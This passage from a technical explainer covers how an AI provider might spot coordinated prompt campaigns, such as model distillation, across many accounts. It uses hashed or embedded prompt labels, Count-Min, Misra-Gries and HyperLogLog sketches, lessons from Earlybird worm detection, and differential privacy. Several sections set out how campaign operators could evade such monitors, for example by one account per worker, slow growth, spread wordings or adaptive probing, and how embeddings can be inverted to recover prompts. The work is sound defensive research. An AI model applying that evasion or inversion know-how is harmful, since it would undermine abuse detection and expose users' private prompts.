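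Most of BinaryShield's protection must therefore come from the redaction and from keeping only the signs. That may be enough, but Gill and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct the text. They also used only English prompts.

### Categories and risk scores

A classifier can reduce a prompt to a category such as "malware", or to a risk score rounded to one decimal place. Paraphrasing a prompt has little effect unless it changes the category or score. But the classifier puts prompts from security engineers and criminals in the same category, and it puts the parts of a split task in separate categories such as programming and shopping.

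Categories are usually too broad to reveal a single campaign. Even if the weapons classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged every prompt in the invented campaign, those would be only about 2 percent of the prompts it flagged that day. A provider could notice a general rise in malware requests by counting categories, but a new version of the classifier can cause a similar jump overnight. A more specific label might combine the category with a cluster number, or use a short description written by a language model.

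### Behaviour without content

The broadest labels don't depend on the wording. A program could label each request by the model it went to and by the ratio of tokens in the answer to tokens in the prompt. A distiller who wants long reasoning in reply to short questions would have a high ratio, but so would a student who asks for an essay. The choice of model is equally ambiguous, because many honest developers switch to a new model as quickly as MiniMax did.

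Timing can be much more informative. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. Campaign software typically runs a fixed number of workers, each of which waits for an answer before sending its next request through whichever account the software selects. If eight workers share 40 accounts, at most eight requests are in progress at once. When one account falls idle, another soon becomes busy, whereas unrelated customers don't take turns like this.

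Khilar measures turn-taking by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the separate accounts. The ratio is 1 for independent users. It falls to about 0.2 when eight workers, each busy 80 percent of the time, pick among 40 accounts at random.

In traffic from a real AI service, Khilar's detectors correctly classified 10 of 11 simulated campaigns and left at least 96 percent of random groups of accounts unflagged. They also found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relays using each account in turn. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method could often find most of the others within 20 minutes. It failed to find the simulated campaigns when it searched all the traffic without any known accounts.

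Rewording a prompt has almost no effect on these patterns, and random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide software that used the accounts in order. An operator can avoid detection by giving each worker its own account, because the traffic then looks exactly like separate customers running ordinary batch jobs. The method also flags honest companies that spread their work over several accounts. A sketch of labelled prompts cannot record turn-taking, which is a property of a group of accounts, so the provider has to keep start and finish times for each account, at least for a while.

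### What the labels leak

An exact hash protects only prompts that nobody can guess. An ordinary graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so a thief could test a very long list of likely questions against a stolen table of hashes. Long, unusual prompts would stay hidden, but hashing each sentence separately makes guessing easier because short sentences are more predictable.

MinHash can reveal a prompt's wording. Each value it keeps is the hash of a real shingle, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only 100 million word pairs. A thief who knows the hash functions could try them all. The 100 values for the data-analyst prompt would almost certainly cover all 12 of its word pairs, which the thief could join into the sentence. Keeping only the band labels makes this much harder.

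SimHash also leaks private information. Google's FLoC, an advertising system tested in 2021 and later abandoned, used SimHash to group people with similar browsing histories. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (Turati, Kubicek and colleagues, 2023) simulated an attack on FLoC using data about films instead of websites. The attack used the hashes to reconstruct at least a tenth of the history for at least 30 percent of users.

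Embeddings reveal the most about the original text. In 2023 Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which guesses a text, computes the embedding of its guess, and uses the difference from the stolen embedding to improve the guess. After many rounds, it exactly recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages. Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and got 94 percent. With another embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, exact recovery fell to 8 percent, though the method still recovered much of the wording.

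Short questions about health are especially easy to recover from their embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested prompts of 60 to 80 characters with a newer OpenAI embedding model and at most five rounds of correction. They recovered 47.4 percent of the health-related prompts and 24.5 percent of the general ones exactly, apart from capital letters and stray spaces. Many health questions follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to guess.

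Attackers also need less preparation than before. Earlier methods required between 100,000 and several million texts paired with their embeddings, while *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents an attack that works on any embedding model without training a new program for each, and reports that the attack recovered sensitive information from over 80 percent of the company emails in its test.

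The common defence is to add random noise to each embedding, and Seputis and colleagues confirmed that this stops the original Vec2Text. But Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a program to remove much of the noise first. On a set of toxic prompts, their reconstructions scored 0.888 for overlap with the original words, compared with 0.891 for embeddings without noise. Seputis and colleagues also found that rounding each number to eight bits sharply reduced recovery and barely affected search. But they did not retrain the attack for rounded embeddings, so this defence may be as weak as adding noise. BinaryShield rounds much further, to one bit, which could make the text harder to recover.

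A cluster number is far safer than an embedding because a number between one and a million contains at most 20 bits, enough to reveal a topic but not a sentence. The program can compute the embedding in memory, record the cluster number, then delete the embedding immediately. Timing data can also be revealing. Khilar notes that eavesdroppers have used the timing and length of tokens to infer the content of encrypted conversations with AI models.

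### Secret keys

Mixing a secret key into the hash stops someone who steals only the table from testing guesses. MinHash and SimHash can also use a key, because similar texts still get similar labels as long as the key stays the same. The key also stops an operator from computing the labels in advance and rewording prompts until their labels differ. The key doesn't hide the counts, so someone who knows which question was popular that day may recognise it from the largest count.

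Keys help less with embeddings. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies every embedding by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number, it changes only the length of each vector, and an attacker can undo it by rescaling all the vectors to the same length. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret may not work either. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) could tell which of several known models a search system was using by looking at the documents it returned.

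Staff or a court with the key can still test guesses. The provider can limit this by rotating the key, which means regularly choosing a new one (every day, for example) and destroying the old one. Once the old key is destroyed, nobody can check a guess against the table made with it.

Rotating the key also prevents the monitor from matching prompts across key periods, because the same prompt gets a different label under each key. If an operator sent one prompt 500 times a day for 20 days, the monitor would record a count of 10,000 under a single key, but 20 apparently unrelated counts of 500 under daily keys. The provider cannot link those counts later because it has deleted both the text and the old keys.

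Changing the key weekly would help with slower campaigns but would leave each table open to guessing for longer. The provider could also run two weekly keys that change on different days, so that at least one key stays the same throughout any campaign of up to three days. Each prompt would then add to two tallies. The provider can keep the malicious text from attacks it already knows and hash it again under every new key, but this doesn't help with a campaign that nobody has noticed yet. Two companies that want to compare labels need the same key, and with it either one could test guesses about the other's customers.

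## Counting items and accounts in a small memory

A monitor needs to count the prompts that carry each label and the accounts that sent them. Three well-known sketches can estimate these counts. Misra-Gries lists the most frequent items, Count-Min estimates how often any given item occurred, and HyperLogLog estimates the number of different accounts.

Cormode's *Misra-Gries Summaries* illustrates the method with a stream of eight labels, A, B, A, C, C, A, B and D, each of which can stand for a prompt. A occurs three times, B and C twice each, and D once.

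### Misra-Gries

Misra-Gries keeps a list of at most k − 1 labels, each with a counter. If an arriving label is already on the list, the program adds one to its counter. If the label is new and the list has room, the program adds it with a count of one. If the list is full, the program leaves the new label out, subtracts one from every counter and removes any label whose counter reaches zero.

With k = 3, the list has room for two labels:

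| Arriving label | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| A | A 1 |
| B | A 1, B 1 |
| A | A 2, B 1 |
| C | A 1 |
| C | A 1, C 1 |
| A | A 2, C 1 |
| B | A 1 |
| D | A 1, D 1 |

The final list contains A, the most frequent item, and D, which is there only because it came last. Misra-Gries guarantees that every item that makes up more than 1/k of the stream is on the list at the end, but other items may be there too. Each round of subtraction cancels the new prompt and one prompt for each label on the list, which makes k prompts with different labels. A stream of n prompts can therefore have at most n/k rounds, so an item that occurs more than n/k times must still have a counter above zero. For the same reason, no count is more than n/k too low. In the example, the limit is 8/3, or about 2.7, and A's count is too low by two.

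The method comes from *Finding Repeated Elements* by Misra and Gries (1982). Other researchers rediscovered it in 2002, according to *Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data* (Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou, 2009).

The invented provider, which receives a billion prompts a day, could set k to one million. The list would then include every item with more than 1,000 prompts that day, and no count would be too low by more than 1,000. Each label takes eight bytes and its counter takes four, so the list takes about 12 MB, plus some space for looking up labels quickly. Storing the labels themselves weakens privacy, because a thief could test guesses against the list.

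### Count-Min

Count-Min is a table of counters that doesn't store the labels themselves. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every label to one of the row's columns. When a prompt arrives, the program adds one to its label's counter in every row. To estimate how often a label occurred, the program looks up the label's counter in each row and takes the smallest value.

Here is the toy stream in a table with two rows and three columns. The letters show which labels share a counter, but the program stores only the numbers.

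| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 (A and D) | 2 (B) | 2 (C) |
| Row 2 | 3 (A) | 3 (C and D) | 2 (B) |

A's counters hold 4 and 3, so its estimate is 3, which is correct. The estimates for B and C are correct too. D shares a counter with another label in both rows, so its estimate is 3 even though it occurred only once.

Sharing a counter can only make an estimate too high, so Count-Min never undercounts. Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2003), in *An Improved Data Stream Summary*, show how large the table must be to limit overcounting. The designer chooses a tolerated error ε, as a share of the stream, and a tolerated chance of failure δ. (This ε has nothing to do with the epsilon that measures privacy.) The table needs

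e/ε columns and ln(1/δ) rows,

both rounded up, where e is about 2.718. In a stream of N prompts, an estimate is then too high by at most εN, except with probability δ.

The proof starts with the amount that other items add to a counter, which averages at most εN/e when each row has e/ε columns. This amount is never negative, so the chance that it exceeds εN in any one row is at most 1/e. The estimate is the smallest of the item's counters, so its error exceeds εN only if the error in every row does. With d rows, the chance of that is at most e^−d, which is no more than δ.

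With ε at one in a million and ten rows, the invented provider needs about 2.7 million columns, or 27 million counters, which take about 109 MB at four bytes each. An estimate may be too high by up to 1,000 prompts a day, and the chance of a larger error is about one in 22,000 for each item. A program that looks up a million items could therefore get about 45 larger errors, several times the ten false alarms a day that the provider's staff might be reviewing. Ten more rows would double the memory and reduce the expected number of larger errors to almost zero.

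Suppose all 10,000 prompts in the invented campaign get the same label. The estimate will almost certainly lie between 10,000 and 11,000, far above what shared counters alone could produce. If the operator spreads the prompts evenly over 100 labels, each label has a true count of 100 and an estimate of up to 1,100. A label with no prompts could have an estimate of 1,000, so the estimates don't reveal the campaign.

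Filtering the stream first reduces the error by removing harmless prompts that cause it. If the filter keeps one million prompts a day, the same table is off by at most one prompt. If 90 percent of the campaign's prompts pass, each of the 100 items has a count of 90 and an estimate of 90 or 91. Filtering does not help when the campaign's prompts pass no more often than anyone else's.

The limit of 1,000 applies to any stream, but the error in real traffic is often much smaller. Cormode and Muthukrishnan note in *Summarizing and Mining Skewed Data Streams* that real streams are rarely uniform. When a few very common items make up much of the traffic, they affect only a few counters, and most other items have at least one row where they don't share a counter with any of them. A provider could therefore use a smaller table for the same accuracy, but it would need to measure its own traffic to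 know how much smaller.

A program can look up the estimated count for any label in Count-Min, but it cannot get a list of labels from it. The program can check every one of a million cluster numbers, but there are far too many possible hashes to check them all. Holland (2025) describes the usual solution in *Scalable Differentially Private Sketches Under Continual Observation*, a paper mainly about adding noise to sketches. The program keeps a separate list of the items with the highest estimates and updates it as prompts arrive. This puts labels back into memory, but only those of the most frequent items.

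Large providers run their models on many servers. Each server can keep its own Count-Min table, and if all the servers use the same hash functions, a central program can add the tables counter by counter. The result is the same as if one server had processed all the traffic.

### HyperLogLog

Counting accounts is harder than counting prompts, because the program must count each account only once, however many prompts it sends. HyperLogLog estimates the number of accounts without keeping a list of them. It hashes each account number into a random-looking string of zeros and ones, finds the position of the first 1, and records the latest such position across all the strings. Half of all strings begin with 1, a quarter with 01 and an eighth with 001. If the latest position is ten, there have probably been about a thousand different accounts. An account produces the same string every time it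 sends a prompt, so repeats don't change the estimate.

A single such record is very unreliable, because one account can have an unusual string by chance. HyperLogLog uses the first few bits of each account's string to divide the accounts into m groups, and keeps a separate record, called a register, for each group. Suppose the eight prompts in the toy stream came from five accounts, and the first two bits divide those accounts into four groups.

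| Account | First two bits (the group) | Next bits | Position of the first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 01… | 2 |
| 2 | 01 | 1… | 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 1… | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 001… | 3 |
| 5 | 01 | 1… | 1 |

Each register keeps the highest position in its group, so the four registers hold 2, 1, 3 and 0. The last is zero because no account fell into group 11.

Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, in *HyperLogLog*, combine the registers M₁ to Mₘ into the estimate

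αm² / (2^−M₁ + 2^−M₂ + … + 2^−Mₘ),

where α corrects a systematic error and is about 0.72 when m is large. This sum gives little weight to a single register with an unusually high value. When there are few accounts and V of the registers are still at zero, the program uses m ln(m/V) instead. For the toy stream that gives 4 ln 4, or about 5.5, for a true count of five.

The standard error, the typical size of the error relative to the true count, is about 1.04/√m, where m is the number of registers. With 16,384 registers, it is 0.8 percent. About 65 percent of estimates fall within one standard error of the true count, 95 percent within two and 99 percent within three.

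In *HyperLogLog in Practice*, Heule, Nunkesser and Hall describe a version built for Google that uses six bits per register. With 16,384 registers, one HyperLogLog takes about 12 KB. A monitor needs a separate HyperLogLog for each item whose accounts it counts, so a million items take about 12 GB.

There are two easy ways to reduce this memory. The first is to store a short list of the registers in use and switch to the full set only when the list would take as much space. Heule and colleagues do this because Google's system made about five million distinct counts a day, and up to 99 percent of the results were 100 or less. At four bytes per entry, an item with 100 accounts needs at most 400 bytes. The second way is to accept larger errors. With 256 registers, one HyperLogLog takes 192 bytes and a million take 192 MB. The standard error rises to 6.5 percent, which is still low enough to tell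 five accounts from 500.

Memory alone is a weak reason to use HyperLogLog here. At 16 bytes per prompt, an exact list of every prompt's label and account would take 16 GB a day, which an ordinary server can hold. But that list would show which account sent which item. A full set of registers reveals much less, but does not by itself provide differential privacy. The short lists that save memory are riskier because each entry keeps about 25 bits of an account's hash. Among 100 million accounts, only about three would share the same 25 bits, so someone with the hash function could come close to identifying the sender.

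HyperLogLog also helps detect slow campaigns, because a provider can combine seven daily records for an item to estimate how many different accounts sent it during the week. To combine two records, a program takes the larger value of each pair of registers. Adding the seven daily estimates instead would count an account seven times if it sent the item every day. The labels and hash functions have to stay the same all week, so another drawback of changing keys every day is that it prevents these weekly estimates.

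### Why the top of the list is mostly harmless

The most frequent items at an AI provider are probably harmless ones, such as software instructions and homework questions. Many real streams roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second most frequent item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the invented provider's traffic followed this law across 100 million different items, about 5,300 harmless items would have at least 10,000 prompts a day. The campaign would rank below all of them, even with all its prompts under one label. About 526,000 items would have at least 100 prompts, so a campaign spread over 100 labels would not stand out among them even if every count were exact.

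A sudden rise is more informative than a high count. The monitor can measure a rise by subtracting yesterday's estimated count for an item from today's. Each estimate may be up to 1,000 too high, so the difference may be off by up to 1,000 in either direction. A rise from zero to 10,000 is still easy to see, while an instruction that a company's software sends 10,000 times every day shows no large rise. The provider would have to measure its own traffic to learn the normal size of harmless rises, such as those after a news story.

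An operator can avoid a sudden rise by starting small and growing slowly. At 5 percent growth a day, going from 100 prompts a day to 10,000 takes 94 days. A monitor can detect this by also comparing today's count with those from a month or a quarter ago, but the provider must then keep old tables and their keys longer.

The number of accounts helps too. Uncommon items mostly come from one person or one program, so an uncommon item from hundreds of accounts is suspicious. Compare three invented items with the same count:

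| Item | Prompts today | Prompts yesterday | Accounts today | Prompts per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in one company's software | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| New homework question | 10,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 1.1 |
| Campaign | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 20 |

The monitor can tell the campaign from the company's software by the rise, and from the homework question by the number of prompts per account. An operator could make the campaign look like homework by spreading it over 9,000 accounts, but that would mean creating or buying 18 times as many accounts. The monitor could use a second HyperLogLog to count accounts opened in the past week, since students asking about homework are unlikely to have all joined in the same few days.

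### How worm detection combined the two counts

Network engineers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Some worms spread across the internet within minutes, but specialists needed hours or days to find a piece of text or code that identified a new one. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes Earlybird, a system that found such pieces automatically. It relied on part of a worm's content staying the same in every copy, and on the copies travelling from many computers to many others.

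Earlybird monitored traffic to and from about 5,000 computers at the University of California, San Diego. It hashed the content of each packet (a small unit of internet traffic) and counted the hashes in four tables of 524,288 one-byte counters, totaling 2 MB. This method is close to a Count-Min sketch with four rows, except that Earlybird raised only the smallest of an item's four counters. That reduces overcounting, because any counter above the smallest must already include counts of other items. Earlybird cleared the tables every 60 seconds.

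Once a piece of content had appeared more than about three times, Earlybird started counting the different addresses that sent and received it. It used small bitmaps, which estimate distinct counts similarly to HyperLogLog. It kept the bitmaps for several hours and raised an alarm when a piece of content had reached 30 sources and 30 destinations. The whole system used less than 4 MB of memory.

The first step removed nearly all the content, since 94.5 percent of it appeared only once in a 60-second interval and over 97 percent appeared at most twice. The second step was just as important, because after ten minutes more than 1,000 repeated strings had at least two sources and two destinations, but only five or six had 30 of each. Two of those came from live worms, and the others were harmless strings that Singh and colleagues put on a list of exceptions.

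Waiting for 30 addresses only slightly delayed the detection of a fast worm. Earlybird could identify the Slammer worm within a second if it required only two sources and two destinations, and within five seconds if it required 30 of each. The lower threshold would have produced about a hundred times as many reports, most of them probably false alarms.

Counting repetitions was not enough to catch a much quieter worm, Kibvu.B. In the 40 minutes after the worm first appeared, Earlybird recorded only 37 attempts to infect other computers, a tiny count on a busy network. But those attempts went to 30 different destinations, which was enough to trigger an alarm. A campaign that sends few prompts from many accounts would produce a similar pattern.

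Over eight months, Earlybird detected every worm outbreak reported on the public security mailing lists that Singh and colleagues followed. They could not rule out that it missed others, because they tested it on live traffic and had no complete record of the attacks. Its false alarms came mainly from more than 2,000 standard strings in email and web traffic, which a program could recognise and exclude. Others came from spam and from popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which many users send pieces of the same file to many others.

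An AI provider would have similar exceptions, such as the standard instructions in popular coding tools. Its list would be harder to maintain, because Singh and colleagues could look at a suspicious string and see that it was an email header, whereas a provider that has deleted the prompts may have only a number. Software companies could send their standard instructions to the provider, which would hash them again under each new key.

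The provider also has less to count, because a worm has both sources and destinations, while prompts from many accounts all go to the same company. Worms have to reach many computers to do their work, but the operator of a campaign decides how many accounts to use.

Earlybird's handling of partial matches could be useful for prompts. It could hash every 40-character stretch of a packet to find a repeated passage wherever it appeared. To save time, it kept only hashes that ended in six zero bits, about one in 64. Identical stretches had the same hash, so Earlybird counted either every occurrence of a stretch or none. A repeated passage of 100 characters had a 55 percent chance of containing at least one stretch that Earlybird counted, and one of 400 characters had a 99.6 percent chance. This would suit a campaign like Alibaba's if the instruction attached to every request was fairly long.

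### Combining the counts at a provider

Like Earlybird, a provider could start counting an item's accounts only once the item's Count-Min estimate passes a threshold. With an error of up to 1,000, a threshold of 2,000 would be sensible because, apart from rare larger errors, every item above it has more than 1,000 prompts. A stream of a billion prompts can contain at most a million such items, so the 12 GB for a million HyperLogLogs is the worst case. If the traffic followed Zipf's law as above, at most about 53,000 items would pass the threshold, and their HyperLogLogs would need about 650 MB.

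This misses accounts that send an item only before it reaches the threshold. It makes little difference for the invented campaign, because almost all of its 500 accounts would appear among the remaining 8,000 prompts. The greater weakness is that the monitor never counts the accounts that send a rare item, such as one of the campaign's 100 wordings.

To count those accounts too, the monitor has to rank items by distinct accounts from the start. Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou call this the "heavy hitters distinct" problem and mention that network defenders solve it to find computers that scan many others for weaknesses. The usual solution combines a method for frequent items with one for distinct counts. For instance, a designer can replace each counter in Count-Min with a small HyperLogLog. The program adds the account to one HyperLogLog in every row, then takes the smallest row estimate as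 the item's number of distinct accounts.

With 192 bytes for each HyperLogLog, the provider's table would grow from 109 MB to about 5.2 GB. Shared cells would still cause errors, but in the count of accounts instead of prompts. The table could overcount an item's accounts by up to 1,000, so the designer could not rely on it to reveal an item sent by 500 accounts.

In the filtered stream, sharing a cell adds at most about one account to an item's count, though the HyperLogLog still has its own estimation error. If 90 percent of the campaign's prompts pass the filter and the accounts choose among the 100 wordings at random, each wording appears in about 90 prompts from about 82 accounts. That is unusual only if few harmless items in the filtered stream have as many accounts.

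### Senders who choose their inputs

The calculations so far assume that nobody chooses prompts to interfere with the counting. An operator might want to hide an item by making its count too low, or make a harmless one look suspicious by making its count too high. The three sketches differ in how well they resist such interference.

Misra-Gries makes no random choices, so its guarantee holds for every stream, including one that an operator designs. An operator can increase the maximum error only by sending more prompts. With k at one million, hiding an item with 10,000 prompts would take a stream of at least ten billion prompts, ten times the provider's normal traffic.

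Count-Min never undercounts, because its counters only go up. But its limit on overcounting holds only if the hash functions are chosen independently of the prompts. An operator who knew the functions could find labels that share counters with a harmless item and send those until the item appeared popular. Many such items would waste the reviewers' time and might lead them to ignore the real alarm.

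HyperLogLog's accuracy depends on the accounts' hashes looking random. An operator who knew the hash function and could choose among many accounts could make a large group look small by using accounts that barely change the registers. The operator could also make a small group look large by using a few accounts whose hashes have an unusually late first 1.

The basic defence is to keep the hash functions secret. Earlybird kept secret the settings that determined which passages it skipped, so the author of a worm could not choose content that Earlybird would ignore. A provider should use a secret key for the hash functions in its sketches as well as for the labels, and assign account numbers itself instead of letting customers choose them.

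Secrecy doesn't prevent the simplest framing, which is to send the harmless prompt itself. If an operator sends a competitor's standard instruction 10,000 times from 500 accounts, the counts are correct but the alarm is misleading. Singh and colleagues describe a similar attack on Earlybird. Someone who had seen an unpublished document could send parts of it around the network as if it were a worm, and the system might block the document when its owner released it.

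They suggest comparing a suspicious string with past traffic before blocking it, although this would not help with a document that had never been sent before. They also suggest slowing the traffic at first and blocking it only if the number of addresses keeps growing. For an AI provider, the equivalent would be to investigate the accounts that sent a flagged item without banning them all.

An operator can also learn about a secret sketch from how the provider reacts. It can send prompts from one group of accounts, see whether the provider bans those accounts, and use the result to choose the next group. Computer scientists call such inputs adaptive. After enough attempts, the operator's choices depend on the secret hash functions even though it never saw them, so the sketch's usual guarantees no longer apply.

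Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer (2025), in *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier*, summarise how many attempts this takes. Attacks on the standard version of HyperLogLog need roughly k answers from a sketch of size k. Other attacks need roughly k² answers but work on almost any distinct-count sketch that servers can merge, whatever formula turns its contents into an estimate. Similar attacks exist for Count-Sketch, a relative of Count-Min that adds some items and subtracts others. Count-Min's guarantee against undercounting still holds, because it doesn't depend on the hash functions.

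If k is the number of registers, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the attack on standard HyperLogLog would need about 16,000 answers for the 12 KB version and about 256 for the 192-byte version. A smaller sketch is therefore easier to manipulate. An operator with thousands of accounts could observe 256 bans, but the attacks assume that the operator sees the sketch's numerical estimates, and a ban reveals much less.

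One defence is a robust wrapper, which runs several copies of a sketch with different hash functions and combines their answers. Hassidim and colleagues proposed one in 2020 that adds noise to the combined answer, using differential privacy to protect the hash functions instead of the users. According to Cohen and colleagues, it needs about √t copies to answer t adaptive questions safely. Answering 10,000 questions would take about 100 copies, raising the memory for a million small HyperLogLogs from 192 MB to about 19 GB.

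Cohen and colleagues reduce this overhead for a relative of HyperLogLog that keeps the k accounts with the lowest hashes. Their sketch can answer a practically unlimited number of questions as long as no account is involved in too many of them. The limit per account grows with k², and falls if the designer wants more accurate estimates. In their simulations, the new analysis allowed 12 to 100 times as many questions as before.

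They also describe a version that stops using any account that has reached its limit. It stays accurate as long as only a small share of the accounts in the sketch have been switched off. This suits ordinary traffic, where most accounts send few of the items being examined. But in a monitor, the accounts that reach the limit first may well belong to the campaign, and switching them off would help hide it.

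An easier defence is to give the operator less feedback. The provider can delay and batch bans so that the operator can't tell which prompts or accounts caused them. This delay may be acceptable for distillation, but not for hacking. The provider can also choose new hash functions every day, which makes anything the operator learned about the old ones useless.

Although the functions change every day, the program can compare today's counts with yesterday's by computing each prompt's label under both the old key and the new one while it still has the text. It looks up the old label in yesterday's table and counts the new label in today's. The provider then has to keep each old key for an extra day, which leaves the old table open to guessing during that day.

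## Adding differential privacy to the counts

Deleting the prompts does not make the remaining sketches private. Anyone who holds a HyperLogLog, the sketch that estimates how many different accounts sent an item, can add a particular person's account to test whether it was already counted. Counting an account a second time never changes a HyperLogLog, so the account was not counted before if the sketch changes, and probably was if it stays the same.

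Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin (2018), in *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy*, calculated how much this test reveals. In a sketch of 1,000 people, a tester who was 10 percent sure that someone was included could become more than 83 percent sure if that person was in the more exposed half.

Smaller sketches reveal less on average. Suppose a HyperLogLog with 256 registers has counted the invented campaign's 500 accounts. An account that is not among them has a 65 percent chance of leaving the sketch unchanged, so if adding an account changes nothing, a 10 percent suspicion that it was already counted would rise to only about 15 percent. But about one account in 128 has such an unusual hash that it would almost certainly change the sketch if it were new. If adding one of those accounts changes nothing, the same suspicion would rise to at least 88 percent.

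Desfontaines and colleagues also proved that redesigning the sketch cannot fix this. A sketch that counts each person only once and can be merged without losing accuracy has to contain information about whom it has already counted. They showed that such a sketch either leaks that information or becomes very inaccurate as it grows. Adding noise does not help unless it also makes merging less accurate.

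Using a secret key in the hash function prevents anyone without the key from running the test. Desfontaines and colleagues warn that even then, someone who knows that a person appears in several sketches can compare the sketches and work out part of that person's hash.

The randomness of the hash can provide a formal privacy guarantee against someone without the key. *Order-Invariant Cardinality Estimators Are Differentially Private* (2022) shows that a sketch of b bits satisfies differential privacy without added noise once it has counted more than b/(1 − e^−ε) accounts. At an epsilon of 1, the 256-register sketch would need about 2,430 accounts, so the guarantee would not cover an item that only 500 accounts had sent. *Sketch-Flip-Merge* (2023) points out that such guarantees depend on secret hash functions, which separate organisations cannot share. It proposes a noisy sketch that stays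 private even when everyone knows the hash function. Desfontaines's theorem implies that this sketch must have some drawback, presumably a loss of accuracy with every merge.

### The guarantee and the noise

Differential privacy compares the day's data, D, with the same data after removing one account's requests, D′. A program M that makes random choices is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

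Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε is the epsilon that measures privacy, not the error of a Count-Min table.

If we ignore δ, seeing the result can multiply the odds someone assigns to any suspicion about an account by at most e^ε. A 10 percent suspicion can rise to at most 23 percent when ε is 1, and to about 11 percent when ε is 0.1.

δ allows a small chance that the program reveals more than this. δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of accounts. A program that published each account's full record with a probability of one in a thousand would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001, yet expose about 100,000 of the invented provider's 100 million accounts. The calculations below use a δ of one in a billion.

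How much noise a program needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one account can change the results in total. If an account can add one to a single count, the sensitivity is 1. The classic recipe, which Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) restate in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, adds Laplace noise with a scale of

b = sensitivity / ε

to each count. Laplace noise is usually close to zero, and its probability density falls by a factor of e with every further b. Removing an account shifts the counts by at most the sensitivity, so it changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. At a sensitivity of 1 and an epsilon of 1, the noise exceeds 4.6 in either direction only 1 percent of the time.

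If one account may add one to each of 20 items, the sensitivity is 20 and every count needs 20 times as much noise. The 1 percent limit rises from 4.6 to 92. Without a cap on what each account can add, one busy coding agent could add thousands to the counts, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide its contribution.

### Capping what one account can add

Designers therefore limit how much each account can add to the counts. Counting an account only once per item per day would reduce the invented campaign's count from 10,000 to 500. The program can also cap the number of items per account and choose at random which ones to count. How much this further lowers the campaign's count depends on how many other items its accounts have.

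| Most items counted per account | Noise exceeded 1 percent of the time (ε = 1) | Campaign's count if its accounts send nothing else | Campaign's count if each account also sends 19 other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 500 | about 25 |
| 5 | 23 | 500 | about 125 |
| 20 | 92 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 461 | 500 | 500 |

A tight cap works best against accounts that exist only for the campaign. Tightening the cap from 20 items to one doesn't help against accounts that mix in other traffic, because it reduces the count as much as the noise. A cap higher than the number of items the campaign's accounts send only adds noise.

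The random choice matters because if the program counted each account's first few items of the day, an operator could send harmless prompts every morning until the cap was full, and the monitor would never count the campaign. To choose at random, the program has to hold each account's labels until the day ends. Even counting an account only once per item requires some record of which accounts have already sent it. These records show who asked what, which the noise is supposed to hide.

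### One release at the end of the day

Publishing the counts once a day is simplest. The program can add the noise to a Count-Min table just once, but each item affects one counter in every row. With ten rows, an account that may contribute up to 20 items can change up to 200 counters.

For many small changes, Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve, works better than Laplace noise. Holland gives the required standard deviation as

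σ = Δ₂ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For 200 counters that each change by one, Δ₂ is about 14 and σ is about 92, compared with 283 for Laplace noise. It needs to be slightly larger to allow for items that share a counter.

In the unfiltered stream, the noise adds little to Count-Min's own error of up to 1,000. But Count-Min reports the smallest of an item's ten counters, which is often one with large negative noise. The noise therefore lowers estimates by about 140 on average, and Count-Min can now undercount, which it never does without noise. Holland found that this sometimes improved accuracy, because the negative noise cancelled some of the overcounting. The filtered stream has little overcounting to cancel. If the campaign uses 100 wordings, each comes from about 82 accounts in that stream, which is less than the standard deviation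 of the noise.

CountSketch handles noise better. It adds some items to its counters and subtracts others, so unrelated items tend to cancel out. To estimate an item's count, the program corrects the signs and takes the median across rows. Extra rows require more noise in each counter, but the median removes most of the increase. With ten rows and a σ of 92 in each counter, the noise in an item's estimate has a standard deviation of roughly 35.

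*Improved Utility Analysis of Private CountSketch* (Pagh and Thorup, 2022) proves that the error in an item's estimate is at most the ordinary error of CountSketch plus an amount that depends on the privacy level and hardly at all on the number of rows. This bound applies to one item at a time. *Differentially Private Linear Sketches* (Zhao, Qiao and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the largest change that the noise makes to any item's estimate. A monitor that checks a million labels a day needs the second kind of bound, since a few of the estimates will have unusually large errors.

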